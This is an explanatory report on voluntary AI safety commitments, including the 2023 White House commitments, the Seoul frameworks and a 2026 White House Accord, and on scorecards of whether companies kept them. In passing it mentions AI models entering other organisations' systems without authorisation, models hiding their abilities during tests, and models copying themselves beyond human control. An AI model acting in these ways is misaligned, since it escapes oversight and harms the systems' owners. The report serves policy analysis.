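# Non-binding AI safety commitments and pooled safety funding: how well they work

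## What counts as a non-binding commitment and a pooled safety fund

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to publish the rules they use to decide whether a model is safe enough, and, more recently, to let outsiders check their work. No court or regulator can enforce these promises, and breaking one carries no set penalty. Some of these companies have also paid into shared funds for safety research. Governments, especially the US government, have often accepted such promises instead of passing laws, so it matters a good deal whether the promises change what companies do.

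A non-binding commitment is a public promise that carries no legal duty and no set penalty for breaking it. Soft law is the broader category of rules, codes and declarations meant to guide conduct without being legally binding. A company makes a commitment when it promises to test its own models, for example, or when it publicly adopts a code of conduct that governments wrote and invited companies to follow. Until a company adopts it, the code is soft law but not a commitment. Most of the promises concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many take the form of a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

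| Date | Instrument | Who signed or issued it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments, first round | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Cybersecurity, watermarks on AI output, research on discrimination |
| September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments, second round | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Much the same as the first round |
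| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | The G7 governments, for companies to adopt by choice | Managing the risks of advanced AI systems |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies at first | Safety frameworks, with thresholds for intolerable risk |
| 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Governments; companies made separate commitments | Security, voluntary measures by industry, policy frameworks |

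The Verge's *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they’ll develop AI responsibly* lists the companies that made commitments in July 2023, and its *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists those that joined in September. Companies made the Washington and Seoul commitments themselves, whereas the G7 code is advice from governments to companies and the New Delhi Declaration is a joint statement by governments. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes a change of tone since the first summit in the New Delhi series, held in Britain in 2023. That summit's declaration focused heavily on safety, while the New Delhi text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures".

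### Three questions about a promise

People who argue about whether voluntary commitments "work" are often answering different questions: whether the company did what it said, whether it would have done so anyway, and whether the risk fell.

The first question is about compliance, which means doing what the commitment says. The second is about additionality, the part of an action or payment that would not have happened without the commitment or fund. The third is about effectiveness, or whether the commitment reduced the problem it was meant to address.

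*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper on agreements between states, uses an example about driving to show that a precise rule need not constrain people more than a general one. If people normally drive at 50 miles per hour on a road, they will all comply with a limit of 55 without slowing down. A sign that reads "drive slowly" would slow them down if they took it to mean ten miles per hour less than usual, even though hardly anyone could prove that a driver had broken the rule. The example also shows that everyone can comply with a rule that has no effect.

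An AI company that promises to hire an outside auditor, and hires one, has complied. If a state law would have forced it to hire one anyway, the promise added nothing. If the auditor reports a serious fault and the company does nothing about it, the company has kept its promise without reducing the risk.

The questions also differ in how hard they are to answer. Compliance can often be checked in public documents, and the scores that outsiders give AI companies for keeping their promises mostly measure compliance. Assessing additionality requires a comparison with what the same company would have done had it not signed, which nobody can observe. The usual substitute is a company that did not sign, but signers and non-signers may have differed before anyone signed, which is called a selection effect. If more careful companies are quicker to sign, they will look better than the rest whether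 or not signing changed anything. Effectiveness is harder still to assess, because the accidents in question are rare or have not happened yet, and the models change every few months.

A promise that doesn't change a company's behavior today may still change it later. A company that tests its models because testing is easy might be tempted to stop when a rival is about to release first, and the promise may then keep it testing. Observers can therefore learn little about a promise's effect until the company has a reason to break it.

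### Obligation, precision and delegation

Calling a promise non-binding describes it on only one dimension. Abbott and colleagues, who wanted a vocabulary that political scientists and lawyers could share, rate agreements on three dimensions.

*Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that legal procedures and legal argument apply to their conduct. The strongest form is an unconditional duty that the parties clearly show they intend to be bound by. The weaker forms, in descending order, are duties with escape clauses, exhortations to "endeavour to" do something, recommendations and guidelines, and texts whose parties expressly deny any legal intent.

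*Precision* is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. At the lowest level of precision, nobody can tell whether conduct complies with the rule.

*Delegation* is the authority that the parties give a third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Dispute settlement ranges from courts with binding powers down through arbitration and mediation to political bargaining. Rule-making and implementation range from binding regulations with central enforcement down through monitoring and publicity to only a forum for negotiation.

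An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, had no legal force and gave little authority to anyone, but it was moderately precise. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but most of its obligations were so general that the parties could hardly breach them. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call an agreement soft if it is weak on any of the scales, which includes vague treaties. The narrower definition, in which soft law has no legal force at all, fits company promises better.

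Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legalization makes parties comply. A low place on all three scales therefore does not prove that a promise has failed. Worryingly, though, they also observe that when no court or agency is available to interpret a vague rule, the people it governs usually interpret it for themselves.

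The scales were designed for states, but they apply well enough to companies. One important difference is that a company is subject to a national legal system, which can turn a voluntary practice into a statutory duty.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine lists the executives as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) listed Musk under SpaceX in September, and reports from December also name SpaceX instead of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed voluntary commitments in July 2023, did not sign the accord.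 *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not describe how capable the systems are.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are the named concerns, along with models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
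2. An internal team that checks whether those controls operate as intended and whether the company fixes the problems that come to light.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports of the internal and external checkers and sees to it that the company acts on them.

Recent disclosures prompted the words about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

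The accord leaves out most of what a lawyer would look for. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, it has no penalty, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. It names no auditor and sets no auditor qualifications, test of independence or method of testing. The companies need not publish what the auditor finds, and there is no rule on what the board committee must do when the auditor reports something serious. AI Central, an opinion newsletter, reports that the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines.

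The missing standard especially affects the third layer. An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety controls. Strictly speaking, an auditor is an evaluator who checks against a stated standard. Until somebody writes that standard, the companies have promised to hire an evaluator, even if they call that evaluator an auditor.

The accord ranks low on obligation, alongside recommendations and guidelines. Trump called it "morally binding", which is a claim about conscience and reputation and doesn't change its legal status. Its precision is low but uneven. Anyone with access could check whether a board committee exists, while whether a company's controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion. Delegation is also low. The text uses the word "independent", and the outside auditor is a third party in the everyday sense, but the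 company chooses and pays that auditor, who has no authority to rule on what the accord means or whether a signatory has broken it. The accord therefore fits the bottom row of Abbott and colleagues' table of eight types, the type that is low on all three, which they illustrate with the Group of 7.

By October, Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director will run a working group on the accord, and that another member will build a system for companies to report breaches and hacks. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but the White House says their first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The accord therefore gains a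 forum and perhaps some monitoring, but still has no one with the power to decide a dispute.

### The dates of December 2026

The task force set the first deadlines on 3 December 2026, when it met representatives of the six companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". How much it adds depends on the verbs the White House used, which were not the same for every date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the fullest record of the wording.

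By that account, these are commitments:

- to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026;
- to announce, by the same day, a process for putting internal controls in place, so that models do not get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways;
- to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

For the remaining date, each company "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance with the accord. This is the only meeting at which directors would check compliance, and the commitment to hold it has the weakest wording.

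Other reports blur the distinction between firm commitments and aims. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, applies "will aim" to all the measures, while Reuters quotes the phrase only for the board meeting. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes the board meeting as an obligation. It also lists roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, due by 31 December. Faisal mentions the roadmaps too, but Reuters does not, so their status is less certain. Even the firm dates are non-binding, and a company that misses one owes nothing to anybody.

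The meeting made the accord more precise but did not change its position on the other two scales. From January 2027 it should be possible to ask each company whether it has an auditor and get a yes or no answer. But as Faisal points out, the December deadline is only for hiring the auditor, there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are meant to monitor. Faisal also reports that the task force, the only public body following the accord, will now deal with the six companies through their own industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, instead of with each company separately.

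### Did the accord add anything?

AI Central objects that the six companies promised what they already did. It says every frontier developer already runs safety teams, commissions outside evaluations and has some board-level oversight of AI. The companies had also publicly asked for more only weeks earlier. Amodei had called for slower development and for outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. If AI Central is right that the commitments lack additionality, compliance will be excellent, but the commitments will deserve no credit for it.

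For the first two layers the complaint is hard to resist. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise observes that many developers already have internal safety teams. For the third layer it is weaker. AI Central gives no evidence company by company, and paying someone to test a new model's skill at hacking is a different job from checking whether the company's own controls keep functioning. The December dates also sit awkwardly with the claim, since a company that already had such an auditor would need no deadline for hiring one. (Unless it gives an existing contractor a new title, which nothing in the accord would prevent.)

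Defenders can argue that the accord adds a check by people other than management, which the National Law Review commentary calls a familiar principle in banking and other regulated industries. The same commentary concedes that an evaluator the company picks and pays is not the same as one a public body appoints. Defenders can also argue that the accord is a step toward law, since it states near its end, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Abbott and colleagues describe this path among states, where non-binding declarations have shaped expectations and eventually led to more binding agreements.

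AI Central reads that sentence as the main benefit to the signatories, because rules modelled on what six large companies already do would cost those companies little and their smaller rivals a great deal. That may be true, and it would make the accord unfair to competitors, but the accord could still help reduce the risk. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

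Another weakness of the argument from future law is that law was coming anyway. Crowell & Moring list state statutes that require transparency plans and incident reports, an Illinois requirement for safety audits, new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, and a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles. If all six companies have an external auditor in 2027, the accord will be one of several possible causes, and nobody will be able to tell from the hiring alone which of them led to it.

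### Why companies might pay for safety research together

Promises of this kind concern what a company does with its own models, whereas the results of safety research can be used by other companies too. Suppose one developer pays for a method that reveals when a model is hiding its abilities during a test, and publishes it. Every rival can then use the method for free, and the first developer can still use it as well. The public also gains, since it would bear much of the harm from an accident. Because the developer receives only part of the benefit, it will fund less of this research than everyone who gains from it would collectively want. Each company also has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. This argument does not apply to all safety research. Work that makes a product more reliable repays the company that does it, and rivals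 cannot use a finding that stays secret.

One answer is a pooled fund, in which several contributors put money under one set of rules to support work that all can use. The best-known case in AI is the AI Safety Fund, which frontier developers and philanthropic donors started in 2023. Contributors may choose how much to give, or an agreed formula may set the amount, which is then called an assessed contribution. The three questions apply here with small changes. A contributor complies if it pays what it pledged. Its payment is additional only if it exceeds what the contributor would have spent on safety research anyway. A company that moves a million dollars from its own laboratory into the fund has not increased research spending, though more of that spending may go to independent research. The fund is effective only if somebody uses the results to make a model safer.

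## Scoring AI companies against their published promises

Compliance is the easiest of the three questions to study, and several groups have scored AI companies on it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt. It scores all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

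The commitments fill three pages and leave much undefined. A promise to protect children, for instance, could mean many things. The researchers therefore divided the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase from the original text, and wrote down what evidence would satisfy each one. A company earns one point for an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 show that it did what the phrase describes, and zero otherwise. Press reports, leaks and outside research count neither for nor against it. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole group then discussed any disagreements.

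### How a score arises

The commitment on model weights is a useful example. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The researchers drew three indicators from this commitment, and three of the companies scored as follows.

| Indicator | Anthropic | Amazon | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps weights in a secure environment | Yes: describes two-person controls and other protections | Yes: describes how it protects weights on its cloud service | No evidence |
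| Has a programme to detect insider threats | Yes: its safety framework mentions one | No: nothing specific to Nova, its main model family | No evidence |
| Limits access to staff who need it | No: mentions access tools, but does not say that they restrict access to weights | No evidence | No evidence |
| Score for the commitment | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Amazon lost the point because the researchers found no information about an insider threat programme for Nova, though Amazon may well run one for the whole company.

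A company's total score is its points divided by thirty, so Anthropic's 24 points gave it 80%. This method gives more weight to commitments with more indicators. Public reporting, which has seven, therefore counts more than rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which have two. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average score would be 49% instead of 53%.

### What the sixteen companies scored

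The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or four points out of thirty.

Model weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues put it at 17% in their abstract, with eleven companies at zero, but their detailed tables give 23% and ten zeros. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the tables but a zero in the introduction. Either way, most signatories had published nothing that earned a point. The next-lowest average, 34%, was for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, which is odd because such rewards only work if people know about them.

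Companies scored highest on marking AI-made images and sound, averaging 92%, but the researchers gave full marks by default to the half that made no such models. They did not do this for the commitment to protect model weights, although they concede that it made little sense for signatories that hardly develop models. Those companies can get zero for it.

### What the scores cannot show

A score of zero may just mean that a company published nothing on the subject. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights well, not disclose how, and score zero without breaking its promise. It might have a good reason for not disclosing this, since a detailed account of how it monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee.

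Some of the points are also easy to earn. All sixteen companies got one for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time. The researchers awarded points for steps in the right direction even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

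Small differences in the ranking, such as OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic, mean very little. The two scorers gave the same answer in 76% of cases before discussion. Because the companies earned about half of all the points, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scoring took considerable judgment.

The scores are also a poor guide to whether the promises changed what companies did, because they have no baseline. Wang and colleagues counted actions from the beginning of 2023, about half a year before the first companies signed, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing before it signed. Every signatory reported what its models can do, which any company would do to sell them. To address this, the researchers recommend that future signatories report what they changed because of their promises.

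The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. These gaps do not by themselves show that early commitment or membership makes companies behave better.

But six of the seven July signatories are the six Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average of those who signed later, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that signing early itself raised scores. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better from the start, which would be a selection effect. Forum membership could also by itself earn a company two of the thirty points, which would account for at most seven points of the members' 34-percentage-point lead.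 The members are also among the largest companies in the field or the most devoted to frontier models, and they publish a lot.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

Each signatory of the Seoul commitments of May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Anyone can check whether a company did so, and although this test is cruder, its result is clearer. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had published a framework by September 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve.

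They also name six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, which both signed in Seoul, appear on neither list. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had demonstrably done what they promised, though some were late. xAI published its final version in August 2025, half a year after the deadline, and left out the specific capability thresholds in its draft.

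The increase from four to twelve is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in this evidence, and it counts in favour of the commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, had not published frameworks either. But two companies make a small comparison group, and both are Chinese and operate under a different legal system. California also now requires large developers to publish frameworks, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to give theirs to regulators, so some companies may have been preparing for those rules as much as keeping a promise. Still, this was the easiest of the early promises to check because it set a date and called for a document that anyone could look for.

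In Seoul, the companies promised to publish frameworks and to include thresholds for intolerable risk in them. The published frameworks are much weaker on the thresholds.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. Each criterion is scored from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

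Anthropic's framework scored 34% and OpenAI's 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's came last with 8%. No framework reached 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. Many use words like "severe" without a measurable condition, so an outsider could not tell whether a model had exceeded the limit.

These scores are low, but the criteria are deliberately demanding and come from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A more informative figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors. At least one company has already put each of those passages in writing, which makes it harder for the others to call them impractical.

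SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in the ranking with 24%, as the researchers disclose. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026, so the score does not reflect the company's current promises.

The bigger limitation is that the scores rate documents, so a company that writes a detailed framework and ignores it would score higher than a careful company that writes little down. The researchers acknowledge this and mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, after promising in its framework to share evaluation results.

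### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026, with evidence up to 3 June. This edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable systems), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

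Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, with 2.66 points on the American scale, on which an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta (1.32) a D+. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety was the weakest domain, with a D+ as the best grade. Z.ai and Mistral still had no safety framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline.

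The Index measures more than whether companies keep their promises. Companies score lower for poor results on safety benchmarks, lawsuits over self-harm and military work. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. None of the three earlier sets of commitments required such an endorsement. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and some reviewers gave a little credit for having signed voluntary commitments. Because the grades partly reflect signing itself, they are poorly suited to testing whether signing improves conduct.

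The grades are also harder to trace than Wang and colleagues' points, which each come with a justification and usually a source. Readers can see the Future of Life Institute's evidence and the average grade, but they cannot work out how the evidence led to the average, because the institute sets no fixed weights within a domain and keeps each expert's grades confidential.

Because the institute repeats the exercise, it can at least track companies over time. Since the previous edition, in late 2025, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Some of this movement may reflect changes in the exercise. The new edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and xAI did not answer the survey this time. The institute hopes that its grades will put pressure on companies through their reputations. Meta's rise, which followed the publication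 of a fuller framework, is consistent with that, but Meta may instead have been responding to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States.

Four companies, including the three ranked highest, have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding rather than the ranking. It is the most worrying finding for this kind of evidence because a company can score well on its current promises while promising less than it used to.

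### Where the scorecards agree and differ

The scores below are on different scales, and only the order of companies within a column is meaningful.

| Company | White House commitments, to December 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Text of safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall conduct, to June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
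| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not covered |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not covered |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not covered |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every column, though not always in the same order. Three groups using different methods reached that result over about eighteen months, so it is probably not just the result of one group's rubric. But the columns are not fully independent. All three rely mostly on what companies publish, which favours companies that publish a lot, and the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI.

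The three columns differ most clearly on how Google compares with Meta. Google is well ahead in the first and last columns, but Meta leads by one percentage point in the middle one. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes more concretely how a disaster might happen and commits the company to more monitoring after release, while Google's leaves more to the company's discretion. Google publishes more safety research and more about its models, which counts in the other exercises but not in theirs. The Index's grades support this explanation, since the gap between the two companies is much smaller for safety frameworks alone, where Google gets a C and Meta a C-, than it is overall.

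xAI likewise looks better on paper. It got a D for its safety framework and an F overall, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the same 22% as Google for identifying risks but only 5% for measures to reduce them.

The individual indicators in the first column are therefore the place to start when checking whether a company kept a particular promise. The overall grade is a broader judgment of how responsible the company seems to informed outsiders.

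### Asking the companies directly

Another approach is to ask the signatories what they have done. Technology companies announced *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The accord had 20 signatories at first and eventually 27, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. They made eight commitments, including to detect deceptive election content, respond to it and be open with the public about their efforts. The Brennan Center (2024), an American law and policy institute, soon called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

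A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed the results. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, a page of progress reports on the accord's website in September, and a request from the Brennan Center itself in December. For each answer, the reviewers rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, leaving out commitments that could not sensibly apply to the company. A company's final rating on each commitment was the best of its three results.

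About 85% of the companies responded to the senator, fewer than half sent a report to the accord's website, and twelve of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, did all three. On average, companies addressed only about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

This design makes a company's silence less ambiguous. A company that does not mention its work on a webpage may never have thought to do so, but one that ignores a direct question has chosen not to answer, and these companies had specifically promised openness. Some ambiguity remains, because every "not met" rating rests on silence rather than on evidence that a company failed to act. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which sets out the method, attributes 65.5% of these ratings to reports that companies never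 sent and the other 34.5% to commitments that companies left out of the reports they did send.

The good ratings have the opposite weakness, because the reviewers took the companies at their word. A rating could therefore depend on how much detail a company gave, as it did for Google's commitment on public education. In its progress report, Google mentioned support for media literacy in general terms, and the reviewers rated the commitment partly met. In its reply to the senator, Google listed information panels and €25 million of funding, and the reviewers rated the same commitment met.

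The review provides little evidence about whether the accord was effective. The Brennan Center acknowledges there is no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024, but crediting the accord for that would require some reason to think things would have gone worse without it.

### What companies say in their defence

One year after the first seven companies signed the White House commitments, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked them what they had done to meet them, and all but Inflection replied. At least eight signatories have also published statements about how they met the commitments, and some claim more than Wang and colleagues gave them credit for.

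The disagreement is often over what the promise meant. Meta says it met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted only information that goes beyond what is public, because public reporting was already a separate commitment. Salesforce cites its rewards for people who find security flaws, but doesn't say that the scheme covers its AI systems, so it got no point. The researchers' reading seems better in both cases, but nobody had the authority to say what the White House text required, and companies interpreted it in their own favour. Anthropic has made its claims easier to dispute by publishing a webpage that lists its voluntary commitments next to what it has done about each.

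Some companies reply that a commitment does not apply to them. The Brennan Center accepted that answer whenever a signatory gave it, and also excused companies such as the chip designer ARM from promises about online content. This is fairer than holding every company to the same list, but it lets a company avoid being assessed on a commitment by saying it does not apply.

The need for secrecy is a better justification for a low score. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about how a company protects its weights could make them easier to steal, and that companies may not be free to reveal what they have told a government. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, which suggests that most of the others could disclose more without making theft easier.

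Cohere disagrees with part of the scoring criteria. Its framework leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk that models act or copy themselves without human control, because it considers the studies of those dangers "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Stelling and colleagues quote this explanation but give Cohere no more than 10% for justifying what it excludes. That seems harsh, since most of the other companies gave no reasons at all. The researchers argue for covering such risks anyway because some of the harms could be irreversible, and a company that waits for mature studies may prepare too late.

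## AI safety promises that became costly to keep

Most of the promises behind these scores required companies to give up little. Since 2023, however, several have conflicted with something a company wanted, such as a product launch, and the companies have responded in quite different ways.

Each case is easier to assess if we know what the company promised, in what words, what it would have had to give up to keep the promise, and what it then did. It may have kept the promise, broken it, delayed it or rewritten it, where rewriting means openly changing or withdrawing the text instead of breaking the promise. Even if a company held back, the promise may not have been the reason.

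| Promise | Cost of keeping it | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of the computing power it had secured, for research on controlling superintelligence | Scarce chips | Gave its main research team far less, according to people who knew the team's work | Broken towards the team; company-wide total unknown |
| Google, 2023: reports on significant new models | A launch some weeks later | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card in April | Delayed |
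| xAI, 2024: a safety framework by February 2025 | Staff time | Published the final version in August 2025 | Delayed |
| Anthropic, before 2026: a pause if its safeguards fell short | Ground lost to rivals | Dropped the pledge in February 2026 | Rewritten |
| OpenAI, 2025: a set level of safeguards, with an exception if a rival releases without them | Ground lost to rivals | Did not invoke the exception for its Astra model | Untested |
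| OpenAI, 2025: a halt to work on models with the most dangerous abilities until it had specified safeguards | Delay to its next leading model | Paused part of the work on Astra in August 2026 | Kept in part |
| OpenAI, 2025: a review of any safeguards that turn out not to work | Staff time | Paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 | Did more than it promised |
| OpenAI, 2025: no release of a dangerous model without sufficient safeguards | A planned launch | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept, on OpenAI's account |
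| Anthropic, 2026: no unconditional pledge to pause | None | Paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Restraint without a pledge |

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means processing power, in practice specialised chips and time on them. Keeping the promise meant using chips that were also needed by the people who trained OpenAI's new models and ran its products.

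OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received close to 20%. Its allocation came from a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between revisions. Tech Brew relays an April 2026 New Yorker report that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%.

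The 20% promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources complained that nobody told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The most natural reading is a fixed amount of computing power spread over four years, which averages 5% of the July 2023 stock per year. But the wording also allows most of it to be left until near the end of the four years, in July 2027.

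OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. That August, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported on a letter to US lawmakers in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI maintained that it had always meant safety work across the whole company, not one team.

That defence is partly right, because the original announcement did say that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. However, the 20% was for aligning superintelligence, and the announcement described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts that existing work towards the 20%, it has changed the promise. Outsiders would need the company's own figures to check whether it kept either version.

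Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, publicly supported the main point when he resigned, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His resignation also shows that breaking a promise can have consequences even when it carries no penalty, though they were evidently not serious enough to get the team its chips.

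A fixed amount of computing power also becomes easier to give away as a company buys more chips. OpenAI refused the team's requests in the first year, when the promised amount was a larger share of its computing power than it would be later. If OpenAI has since provided the rest, it did so when this interfered less with its other plans, and after it had dissolved the team that was supposed to use it.

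### Late documents from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. It had promised the White House in 2023 to report on significant new models, but the promise set no deadline. Google said the first release was experimental and the documentation would follow. But the public could already use the model, and anyone who wanted to read about its dangers first had to wait. If a company can postpone its duty to report by calling a release experimental, it decides when that duty begins.

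xAI, whose safety framework came half a year late, had less room for interpretation, because the Seoul commitments set a date.

Google and xAI would have lost little by finishing these documents on time. Waiting for a model card might have delayed Google's launch by a few weeks in a very competitive market, while xAI could have published its framework without holding back any product. These two cases are therefore weak evidence about what companies do under serious pressure. They suggest that companies can miss deadlines they promised to meet even without such pressure, if being late has few consequences.

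### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model is High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is Critical if it would create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

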